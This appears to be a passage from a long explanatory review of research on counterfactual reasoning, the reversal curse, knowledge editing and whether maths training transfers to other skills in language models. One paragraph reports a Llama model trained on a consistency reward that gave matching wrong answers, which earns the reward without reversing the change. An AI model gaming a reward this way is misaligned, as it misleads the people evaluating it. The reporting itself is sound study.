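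Percentages also understate the drop for weak models because the lowest possible score is 1. LFM2-24B fell from 2.11 to 1.51, which is 28% of its score but more than half of its points above the minimum. For GPT-6.1-Sol, measuring from the minimum changes the drop only from 5% to 7%.

GPT-6.1-Sol did less well on safety, averaging 3.08 out of 5 for avoiding physical and social harm. The judge scored harm against the full background of each case, including dangers that the request did not reveal. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacked a fact about the person's life, rather than that it failed to use a fact it had.

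## Changing a premise and changing it back

Base-9 addition and the other altered tasks give the solver all the information it needs. A question about what would have happened in a particular case often leaves out some of that information, which the solver has to infer from what did happen.

### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, called association, intervention and counterfactuals. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues illustrate them with a garden sprinkler. Invented numbers for this example show how much the answers can differ. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a gardener runs the sprinkler on 80% of dry days and never in the rain. The grass gets wet if it rains or the sprinkler runs.

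| Level | Question | Chance of dry grass |
|---|---|---|
| **Association** | Someone finds the sprinkler off. Is the grass dry? | 17% |
| **Intervention** | Someone keeps the sprinkler off, whatever the weather. Will the grass be dry? | 50% |
| **Counterfactual** | The sprinkler ran and the grass got wet. Would the grass have been dry with the sprinkler off? | 100% |

Out of 100 days, the sprinkler is off on all 50 rainy days and on 10 of the 50 days without rain. Finding it off therefore suggests rain, and the grass is dry on only 10 of those 60 days. Keeping it off every day doesn't affect the weather, so the grass is dry on all 50 days without rain. The counterfactual case starts from a day when the sprinkler ran. It can't have been raining that day, so without the sprinkler the grass would certainly have been dry.

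Pearl writes the three quantities as P(y | x), P(y | do(x)) and P(y_x | x′, y′). The last is the chance that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

A model could know exactly how often sprinklers and wet grass occur together and still get the last two answers wrong. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states the general result that, without causal assumptions, observed frequencies don't determine the answers at the higher levels. Causal knowledge isn't enough either, because a model that knows what wets the grass but thinks it rains on only 10% of days would answer 90% to the intervention question.

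### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's method for counterfactual questions has three steps. *Abduction* infers the hidden conditions from what happened, *action* changes the premise, and *prediction* works out the result under the same hidden conditions. In an example from Vashishtha and colleagues, Ravi orders six catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the food and an unstated fee for each tray. The total is $353.88, and the question is what it would have been for 11 trays.

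1. Abduction: the food costs 6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88. The other $3.00 must be fees, so the fee is $0.50 per tray.
2. Action: change six trays to 11, and keep the price, discount and fee.
3. Prediction: 11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = $648.78.

In symbols, the total is y = f(x, u), where x is the number of trays and u is the hidden background. Abduction finds u from the actual x and y, and the counterfactual answer is f(x′, u), where x′ is the new number of trays and u is unchanged. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that a model can produce a plausible outcome for each of two actions and still get the counterfactual wrong, if the hidden conditions differ between them.

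If the problem states the $0.50 fee, the solver can ignore the $353.88 and price 11 trays from scratch. The question is still phrased as what would have happened "if instead" Ravi had ordered 11, but it tests only intervention.

Vashishtha and colleagues make the same objection to many published tests, including base-9 addition, where the prompt states the base, so the model has nothing to infer. Wu and colleagues used those tasks to look for general procedures, so the objection applies more to the name of their test than to its results.

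### Programs with a hidden number

To test abduction directly, Vashishtha and colleagues generated short Python programs. They give the model the code, an input x and the result, but hide one or more other numbers that the program used. The model has to say what the result could have been for a different x. Each question also has an interventional version that includes the hidden numbers.

In one of these programs, the hidden number r is a whole number from 2 to 8. If x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose it returned 96 for x = 16. Then r must be 6, and for x = 10 the program would have returned −4.

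Some programs return only a remainder, so several hidden numbers may fit the same result. If this one returned the remainder after division by 16, a result of 0 for x = 16 would fit r = 5, 6, 7 or 8. The correct answer for x = 10 would then be the whole set {11, 12, 13, 14}.

Vashishtha and colleagues say that two reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, are nearly perfect on the interventional programs but right less than half the time on the counterfactual ones. In their detailed results, scores fall below half only for programs with three hidden numbers. The table gives the percentage of counterfactual questions for which each model listed exactly the right set of answers.

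| Type of program | o4-mini | QwQ-32B | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short if-else** | 76.2% | 54.9% | 60.6% | 25.6% |
| **Long if-else** | 90.2% | 73.0% | 59.0% | 32.9% |
| **While loops** | 74.4% | 58.5% | 46.9% | 4.4% |
| **Three hidden numbers** | 42.3% | 41.3% | 58.8% | 41.7% |

The scoring exaggerates the gap between the two versions. An interventional question has one right answer, while a counterfactual one may have several, and a model that finds three out of four gets no credit. With partial credit, o4-mini's score on short if-else programs rises from 76.2% to 91.1%. The printed prompts also don't give the range of the hidden numbers, so a model may list answers that follow from values outside that range. This could affect programs with three hidden numbers most, and might help explain why o4-mini did no better on them than GPT-4o.

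Word problems like Ravi's are a cleaner test because the hidden amount has a single value. All eight models scored lower when they had to infer that amount, with drops of 6.6 to 24.5 points. GPT-4o fell from 93.1% to 68.6%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 95.1% to 82.2%.

But inferring the fee also makes the problem longer. The tray problem takes about eight calculations with the fee hidden and four with it stated, so if arithmetic slips were the only source of error, a model's counterfactual score would be roughly the square of its interventional score. For GPT-4o that would be 87%, far above its actual 68.6%, so it probably had trouble with abduction. Five of the eight models did better than this estimate, so the extra length could explain their whole drop. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, scored 73.1% against an estimate of 64%.

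Vashishtha and colleagues also had o4-mini grade the models' written reasoning on the programs. Larger Qwen models calculated more accurately but didn't plan better. The researchers count trying every possible hidden value as a planning failure, and the top mark in their grading scheme is for solving an equation instead. That seems harsh, since trying all seven values of r in the program above is a sound way to find it.

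Training on short if-else programs helped, but how far the improvement spread depended on the training method. Fine-tuning on another model's worked solutions raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on such programs from 13.9% to 59.0%, but lowered its score on while loops from 3.3% to 2.1%. Reinforcement learning raised the two scores to 67.8% and 8.1% and, unlike fine-tuning, also improved performance on the word problems. So the model could apply some of what it learned from code to shopping bills, though it still failed on most while loops.

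*METER* (2026) reports a similar decline across Pearl's levels when models answer questions about a text. GPT-5 scored 93.0% at identifying causal relations, 82.2% on interventions and 72.1% on counterfactuals. The questions differ between levels, though, so the later ones may simply be harder.

### Automatic changes to existing problems

Writing such problems by hand is slow. In *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), Xu, Lawrence and colleagues automate the work. They represent each original problem symbolically, as a program that solves it. Their software changes something in that program and runs it to get the new answer, and GPT-4o describes the change in English. GPT-4o then translates the new problem back into code, and they keep the problem only if that code gives the same answer as the changed program.

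Xu and colleagues arrange the problems in three levels modelled on Pearl's. "Observe" is the original problem. "Mutate" changes its numbers or adds irrelevant information. "Imagine" keeps the original text and adds a sentence that revises it. In a problem about selling the eggs left over after breakfast and baking, the added sentence might change how many eggs go into the muffins. Other additions make one quantity depend on a new one, or set a quantity to zero unless some condition holds.

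Most models scored around 95% on the original grade-school maths problems. Nearly all lost about 10 points when only the numbers changed, and more when a sentence revised the problem. The extra step in the revised problems doesn't explain the difference, because models did worse on revised problems with three steps than on originals with seven.

Invalid questions don't explain it either. A manual check found that between 0% and 6.67% of each type were faulty. (Xu and colleagues say they checked 50 of each, but 6.67% of 50 isn't a whole number. The figures would fit 60.)

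Some of the added sentences are strange, however. In one problem, Sherry is 25, Sydney is twice as old, and Randolph is five years older than Sydney. The added sentence says that Randolph will reveal his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, and that the solver should otherwise assume his age is 0, so the expected answer is 0. A model that answers 55 has failed to follow the instruction, but it has worked out Randolph's age correctly. Most models also did significantly better when the worked examples in the prompt included altered problems, so unfamiliarity with the format accounts for part of the drop.

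These problems don't require abduction because the added sentence states the new value or rule. By the standard of Vashishtha and colleagues, even the "imagine" level therefore tests intervention.

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) takes a more formal approach. It gives a model a chain of causes with made-up names, such as "Ziklo", and asks whether the last event would occur without the first. The names prevent the model from relying on what it knows about real causes. Such knowledge can affect accuracy even in other formal tests. *Caliper* (2026) found that replacing the variable names in the causal benchmark CLadder with placeholders lowered accuracy on counterfactual questions by 2.7 points.

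Most models in the original CounterBench study scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and several gave the same answer to nearly every question. Six frontier models from 2026 score between 76.7% and 85.7%.

### Restoring the original premise

All these tests need an answer key. In *Better Think Thrice* (2026), Lin, Xu and colleagues propose one that doesn't, which they call *double counterfactual consistency*. The model answers a question, changes a premise and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. For example:

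1. Three boxes hold four pens each. How many pens are there? (12)
2. Suppose each box held five pens. How many would there be? (15)
3. Now suppose each box held four pens again. How many would there be? (12)

The model passes if its first and third answers are the same, whether or not they are right. Its score on a set of questions is the percentage it passes.

| Answers | Result | Possible explanation |
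|---|---|---|
| 12, 15, 12 | Pass | Follows both changes |
| 12, 12, 12 | Pass | Ignores both changes |
| 13, 16, 13 | Pass | Follows both changes, but always counts one pen too many |
| 12, 15, 15 | Fail | Ignores the second change |

A model that answers 12 throughout gets a perfect score, even though it is insensitive to the number of pens. The third answer doesn't depend on a correct middle answer, although Lin and colleagues argue that it does. Once each box holds four pens again, the solver can multiply three by four without using the 15.

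The middle answer therefore needs its own check. If a program made the change, as in RE-IMAGINE, that program can also calculate the correct answer. Otherwise, a tester could ask about three boxes of five pens as an ordinary question in a separate conversation and compare the two answers. This would still require no answer key, and it would catch the model that always answers 12, unless it also answered 12 in the separate conversation.

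In this study, the models also wrote their own changes, and they sometimes failed to write a proper reversal. For example, a problem from GSM-Symbolic asks how many of Sophie's 62 toys are bouncy balls, and the answer is 14. Microsoft's Phi-4 changed the total to 70 and correctly answered 22. It then restored the total to 62, but added that Sophie had miscounted her stuffed animals and had six instead of eight. Phi-4 correctly answered 16 for this new problem, but it failed the consistency test because its answer did not return to 14.

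### Consistency, accuracy and resampling

Lin and colleagues tested six fairly small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. They compared the consistency score with a strict form of accuracy, in which the model answers the same question twice and gets credit only if the two answers agree and are correct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, most models had higher accuracy than consistency. On CruxEval, a set of questions about the behaviour of short programs, consistency was generally higher than accuracy. Both scores were low on the competition problems in MATH.

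Lin and colleagues take the GSM8K result as a sign that models have memorised the problems. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the consistency test requires a model to invent a change and then undo it. Phi-4's mistake shows how a model that can solve the problem may fail to undo the change. On CruxEval, consistency can exceed accuracy because matching wrong answers count as consistent.

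The test can also serve as a filter. The researchers had models repeat the procedure until the first and third answers agreed, which took an average of 3.97 attempts. On altered GSM8K problems from RE-IMAGINE, this usually improved accuracy substantially over asking directly or including two worked examples. The exception was Qwen on problems with irrelevant information, where the worked examples seem to have disrupted its usual way of reasoning, but it improved when the prompt gave only instructions. On altered CruxEval problems, the filter helped Llama models and hurt the others, and on the original GSM8K it added little or nothing to the effect of the worked examples.

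Some of these gains probably don't come from the counterfactuals. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time and gives each of five wrong answers 10% of the time. If it answers the question twice, independently, both answers will be right 25% of the time, and both will be the same wrong answer 5% of the time. Keeping only the pairs that agree raises accuracy from 50% to 25/30, or about 83%, without changing any premise.

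The filter also uses far more computation. It generates three answers per attempt, so 3.97 attempts come to about 12 answers per question, while each comparison method generated one. A fairer comparison would have used the most common of 12 answers to the original question. Lin and colleagues mention this method but don't test it.

In the standard version, all three steps appear in one response, so the model has its first answer in context when it writes the third and may copy it. The risk of copying is greater when developers use consistency as a training reward. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B this way for longer than they normally would, and tested it on the problem about Randolph's age. It answered 55, "cannot be determined" and 55. The first 55 is wrong, and the model never reversed its change, but the answers match, so they would earn the reward.

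Lin and colleagues recommend stopping the training early. They also suggest running the steps separately and passing only the previous answer to the next step, which takes more compute but prevents direct copying. This would not catch a model that answers 12 every time, because such a model can repeat its first answer without having it in its input.

### Rewriting stories

Everyday counterfactual questions rarely have numerical answers. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues ask models to rewrite a short text as if one event had been different, and they illustrate the task with an old philosophical example. Kennedy died, so if Oswald didn't shoot him, somebody else did. But assuming Oswald acted alone, Kennedy would have lived if Oswald *had not* shot him. The first conditional revises a belief about who fired, while the second changes an event and keeps the background, including the absence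 of another gunman.

CoBe has 2,377 such texts. In one of them, Professor Vance has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on the way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked what would have happened if he had listened to music, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that the sky would have been clear. The expected answer is that it would still have been cloudy, since music doesn't affect the weather.

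Frontier models averaged 53.94%, and their most common error was changing events that the new premise would not have affected. The average is low partly because a response passes only if it meets every criterion for its text. A model that met each of three criteria 81% of the time, independently of the others, would score about 53%.

Some expected answers are also debatable. In one text, a surgeon sees a fractured femur and schedules surgery, and the model has to rewrite the text as if he had recommended physiotherapy instead. Claude Opus 4.7 replaced the fracture with soft-tissue inflammation. The official answer keeps the fracture and has the baffled staff complain to the medical board, which is correct by Pearl's rules because the recommendation didn't cause the injury. But plenty of human writers would surely change the injury too, to make the surgeon's decision sensible. Raghavan and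 colleagues found little difference in results between three wordings of the request, but all three asked for a rewrite.

### Scoring open-ended answers

Some questions have no single correct answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 such questions in a benchmark called WhatIfBench. Of these, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 combine the two.

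GPT-5.4 turns each response into a graph of claims, with arrows for the relations between them. For example, the graph for "Without smartphones, people would carry separate cameras, so camera makers would keep more customers" has an arrow from the missing smartphones to the separate cameras, and another from the cameras to the customers. For each causal arrow, GPT-5.4 checks whether the response clearly states both claims and the causal link between them. The *process score* is the percentage of causal arrows that pass. A second score, based on criteria written for each question, covers faithfulness to the premise, important mechanisms and uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two.

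GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge left the order of the six models unchanged and changed their final scores by only 0.63 points on average. The scores also correlated fairly well with human ratings, at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human raters.

Wang and colleagues examined the responses that scored below 60. Missing or unsupported causal links were the most common problem for every model, affecting 49.3% of GPT-5.5's weak responses and 60.6% of Claude's. Drift from the premise affected 14.5% and 30.3%, respectively. Drift is the more direct failure of coherence, since the model applies the premise at first and then stops.

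The process score depends on how explicitly a response connects its claims, so a score of 65 doesn't mean that 35% of the reasoning was wrong. A good writer who leaves an obvious link unstated loses marks. The score also doesn't measure whether the links are true. Human checkers judged roughly one in ten extracted arrows invalid, so even a flawless response could lose points. Without scores for answers written by people, it's hard to know what a good result would be.

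### Small transformers that learn abduction

None of this means that language models are incapable of abduction. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small models from scratch to do it with numbers. They used a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most current language models, with the same basic design as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but far smaller. Each problem lists pairs of numbers that follow

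y = βx + u,

where β is the same for every pair in the problem and the noise u varies from pair to pair. The model is not told either value. The prompt then picks out one pair and asks what its y would have been for a different x.

Suppose β is 2, which the model can estimate from the list, and the chosen pair is x = 3, y = 7. Then u = 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, and the answer for x = 5 is 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. A model that used only the general trend would answer 10, which is the best prediction for a new pair with x = 5 but leaves out the u of 1 that belongs to this pair.

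The transformer learned to make these predictions with close to the lowest possible error, and its accuracy improved as the list grew. Older kinds of network, which read a sequence one item at a time, also learned the task but needed more examples in the prompt.

Miller and colleagues' mathematical argument requires that x and y determine the noise uniquely. This holds when the noise is added or multiplies a nonzero number, but not when a program returns only a remainder. They also found that models with more layers did better than models with the same number of attention components in a single layer, and that more varied training data lowered the error, even on problems drawn from a different distribution.

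Removing attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in the text, made the task impossible. This was inevitable, because without attention the network has no access to the chosen pair when it makes its prediction.

In another experiment, the models had to continue a simulated predator-prey history from a different starting point, keeping the same random disturbances. The transformer could also do this, though one of the older networks had the lowest error.

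Miller and colleagues trained these models on thousands of problems of the same type they were tested on, in a fixed format that pointed to the relevant pair. A model trained on ordinary text has to recognise that Ravi's bill contains a hidden fee before it can calculate the fee.

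## Teaching a fact or skill and testing it elsewhere

When a model answers a question about Tom Cruise's family, outsiders can rarely tell which sentences about that family were in its training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a model something new in one form and testing it in another. If they invent the fact, they know every sentence the model learned it from. A correct answer in a form not used in training must then come from generalization or a lucky guess.

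A model can fail these experiments because it didn't store the information in its parameters (*weights*), or because it stored the information but doesn't retrieve it when a question calls for it. The training method can cause either problem, for instance by never rewarding the model for connecting two pieces of information.

### Reversing a fact

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 such facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible. The table shows how often the model then answered new questions correctly.

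| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| **Name first** | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| **Description first** | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The right name did not even become more likely. In 12 training runs on models of four sizes, its average probability never differed significantly from that of a random name from the training set. This comparison could have hidden a small gain if the random names included people from the description-first facts, because the model had learned to produce those names after a description.

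The same models could reverse a fact when the prompt stated it. All versions of GPT-3, including the smallest, answered 100% of the reversed questions correctly in nearly every test. This task is easy because the model can copy the name from the prompt, but the result shows that the reversed question itself was not the obstacle.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When given the parent, it named the child in only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. This is weaker evidence than the tests with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training data stated each relationship in each order.

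The training method is the most likely cause of the reversal curse. A model that learns from "A is B" by predicting the next word practises producing B after A but not A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that such training leaves zeros in the part of the weights that would need to store the reverse facts. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues improved results by also training on text in reverse order, with names left intact.

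*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that Gemma-3 4B, a newer but small model, still scored near 0% on reversed questions after ordinary next-word training. Hiding some words of each fact and training the model to write out the full sentence raised its score to 45.0% on the invented celebrities and 16.7% on facts about nonsense words. When the training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, the score was 0% on both sets.

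Even after the successful training, the model seemed to store the two directions separately. Its internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't distinguish the difference between those states from the difference between the states for two unrelated facts. A more complicated link might still exist. But if the model does store the two directions separately, it passes the reversal test without a coherent representation, much as a phrase book can contain both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John".

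### Changing one fact and checking its neighbours

*Knowledge editing* changes a fact a model already holds, usually by adjusting a small part of its weights. A successful edit should also change whatever follows from the fact and leave everything else unchanged. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests this with six kinds of question. In its main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

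| Question after the edit | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Now includes Prince |
| What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Now includes Nicholas's profession |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Nicholas |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Nicholas |
| Who is Prince's other sibling? | Still Tyka Nelson |
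| Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

The last answer is debatable. Cohen and colleagues generated questions using several rules, one of which is that siblings have the same mother. By that rule, the edit must also change the mother of either Prince or Nicholas, unless they are half-brothers. As with the choice of φ earlier, a tester has to decide what a change implies before calling a model inconsistent.

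Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, models edited with the three methods that alter weights averaged between 38% and 66% correct. They did well when a question used another name for the same person, but much worse when it asked about a logical consequence of the edit. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, answered 53.8% of the logical questions correctly when the editing method ROME was applied to randomly chosen entities, but only 5.5% when it was applied to popular ones, which have more connections to other facts.

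Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better. GPT-3 averaged 78% to 90%, but it got only 31% to 69% of the logical questions right. In a sample of its responses to logical questions, it declined to answer 49% of the time, so its low scores on them partly reflect a tendency not to answer when the premise is imaginary.

In a sample of failures after weight edits, the models gave their old answers only 20% to 27% of the time. They more often said that the answer was unknown, named something else or produced unrelated text. If the edits had only failed to spread, the models would usually have given their old answers, so this suggests that the editing method disturbed nearby knowledge without updating it. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes similar damage, in which an edit changes seemingly unrelated facts whose internal representations are close to that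 of the edited fact.

These editing results come from older models, but newer work finds a similar problem with ordinary fine-tuning. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on facts from biomedical and academic databases. In one example, a model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and was then asked which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos.

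The models recalled 97% to 99.8% of the individual facts but answered only 5% to 18% of these two-step questions correctly. But when asked what two entities had in common, they answered 77% to 98% correctly. That question is easier because the model has already learned to give the same answer for each entity separately.

Dai and colleagues then copied the model's internal state for the first entity (here, the embryo) from one layer to another while the model was answering. At the best locations, this raised two-step accuracy to between 18% and 54%. The copying added no new information, so the model must have stored more than it was using, and the failure was mainly one of retrieval. The figures are upper bounds because the researchers chose the locations by checking which ones produced correct answers. But a training method based on the same idea, with one fixed pair of layers and no copying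 at test time, also nearly doubled two-step accuracy in a Qwen model.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the questions. Embryos express many proteins, so a model could name a different drug and be right about biology but wrong about the two facts it had just learned.

Supplying the facts in the prompt avoids the need to retrieve them from the weights, but it doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) gave models information that conflicted with what they had learned in training. In programming tasks, they often didn't use the new information. In nearly half the cases where they used all of it correctly, the program still didn't work.

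### From one language to another

A researcher could teach a model in English the invented fact that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and then ask in Swahili who directed it. This would test whether the model can use a fact learned in one language when asked in another. Asking about ordinary facts is less informative, because the model may have read them in both languages.

A model's accuracy in each language doesn't show whether it knows the same facts in both. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly in English and 50% in Swahili. The share it answers correctly in both could be between 30% and 50%. If knowing a fact in one language were independent of knowing it in the other, the overlap would be about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. If the overlap were 50%, the model would know in English every fact it knows in Swahili. Even that wouldn't prove that it stores each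 fact once for both languages, because famous facts are likely to appear in both languages' texts and the model could learn them separately from each.

Matching wrong answers are better evidence of a common source than matching correct answers, as in the "10 and 10" example. If the model names the same wrong director in both languages, its answers are consistent but inaccurate.

A failure in Swahili could also mean that the model misunderstood the question. The tester can check by putting the fact in the prompt in English and asking the Swahili question again. If the model now answers correctly, it understands the question but could not get the fact from its weights. The tester can then ask the question in English, without the fact in the prompt, to see whether the model never stored the fact properly or stored it but failed to retrieve it for a Swahili question.

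The order of the training text may matter across languages too. Berglund and colleagues describe work by Grosse and colleagues (2023), who estimated how much individual training examples influenced the output of models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a model translated English into Mandarin, examples with the English first had far more influence than examples with the Mandarin first. This looks like the reversal problem again, and suggests that the training method causes it.

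### Putting scattered examples together

Models can sometimes combine pieces of information that never appear together. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The model could then name the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

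A model can identify Paris from distances but fail to reverse a simple sentence. One likely reason is that treating the mystery city as Paris helps the model predict every distance in the training text, but learning that the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington doesn't help it predict sentences that begin with her name.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, examine which existing facts a model can build on in this way. They take a relation that the model knows, such as the continent of each place, and replace its answers with arbitrary animals:

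1. Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", but the model never sees this rule.
2. The model learns that the emblem of Paris in an imaginary novel is a crab, and learns the emblems of other places in the same way.
3. The researchers ask for the emblem of Munich, which was not in the training.

A model that answers "crab" must have used the fact that Munich, like Paris, is in Europe. Continents and animals are paired at random, so the model cannot have learned the answer from earlier text.

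Mehri and Schütze tested 11 models on 70 relations. All the models learned the training examples perfectly, but their performance on new cases varied widely between relations. The best predictor of this performance was how easily a simple probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The correlation within each model was between 0.87 and 0.92, and still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often the subjects appeared in text and the size of the relation.

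Some of this correlation is unsurprising because fitting a probe and fine-tuning a model on animal labels both involve learning to sort the same internal states into groups. Relations that are easy for one should therefore be easier for the other. Still, the result shows that a model may be able to output a fact but have it stored in a form that new learning can't easily use.

### Mathematics training and other subjects

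The same approach works for skills. Developers often train models on mathematics because a program can check the answers, and they hope the improvement will carry over to other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of maths problems, once by fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions and once by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

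| Average score | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths** | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| **Other reasoning** | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| **Other reasoning without ACPBench** | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| **Tasks that need little reasoning** | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 as the reinforcement-learning average for other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

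Huan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning on maths transfers well, while fine-tuning often makes models forget other abilities. They found the same pattern in more than 20 existing models. Their measure, the Transferability Index, is

TI = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere) / (average relative gain in maths),

where the relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the starting score.

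This index is very sensitive to low starting scores. On ACPBench, a planning test, the reinforcement-learning model rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%. That test accounts for 87% of the total relative gain on the four other reasoning tests. The index also divides by the maths gain, so a second fine-tuned model that had barely improved at maths scored 741.5, by far the highest value in the controlled study.

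Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with the same maths data. They measured a starting score of 54.3 on ACPBench for the same Qwen model, so the original score of 10.7 probably reflects a problem with the format of its answers. With the 54.3 baseline, the index for reinforcement learning would fall from about 80 to about 14.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a Gemma model. The table gives some of their scores before training, after fine-tuning (FT) and after reinforcement learning (RL).

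| Test | Qwen before | Qwen FT | Qwen RL | Gemma before | Gemma FT | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths (MATH500)** | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 82.9 |
| **Programming (LiveCodeBench)** | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| **Science (GPQA Diamond)** | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| **Using software tools (ToolUse)** | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
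| **Following instructions (IFEval)** | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| **Spotting false statements (HaluEval)** | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |

Like Huan and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually did less harm than fine-tuning, but it didn't reliably help. Qwen got better at science and worse at using tools, while Gemma did the opposite. Qwen also lost almost seven points in following instructions, where Huan and colleagues had reported a small gain.

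Some of the losses can't be due to missing knowledge. HaluEval requires a "Yes" or "No" answer, so a model that had forgotten everything could still get about half the questions right by guessing. A score of 0.0 almost certainly means that the model stopped answering in the required form. In one tool-use question, the original Qwen correctly made a single request for facts about axolotls. After reinforcement learning on maths, it made the same request but then generated a made-up reply and repeated the request, so the response was marked wrong. The model still had the skill, but the training had changed how it responded.

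### Longer training and more solutions

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that fine-tuning seems to transfer poorly partly because researchers stop training too early. The team fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 20,480 maths solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model showed the familiar pattern of large gains in maths and small gains or losses elsewhere. After eight passes, it had improved from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA Diamond and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming. Its score for following instructions fell at first, then recovered to 68.9%, above its original 64.2%.

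The recovery is good evidence that the earlier losses occurred because new habits interfered with abilities the model still had. The training data contained only maths throughout, so the model couldn't have relearned its other abilities from scratch. Cheng and colleagues stopped their fine-tuning after one and a half passes through the data, so their results may overstate the lasting damage.

Longer training doesn't help every model. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models gained little or got worse, and often copied the length of the solutions without reasoning better. Even the stronger models became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

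Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out another unfair comparison. In their setup, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while fine-tuning usually gets one correct solution. When they gave fine-tuning as many solutions, about 138,000 including incorrect ones, it did about as well as reinforcement learning on tasks outside maths. The best mixture of solutions did better, but 90% of it came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning alone could have reached that result.

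Answer format also affects these scores. On MMLU-Pro, where each question has up to ten options, one of the models fine-tuned on a single solution per problem scored 1.1%, which is worse than random guessing.

Other 2026 results still favour reinforcement learning. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), fine-tuning on correct proofs scored 97.3% on the logic task used for training, compared with 90.3% for reinforcement learning, but its gains did not transfer to other tasks. Fine-tuning can evidently transfer under good conditions, so failures like this one are better evidence of problems with the data and training schedule than of a fixed limit of the method.

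### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

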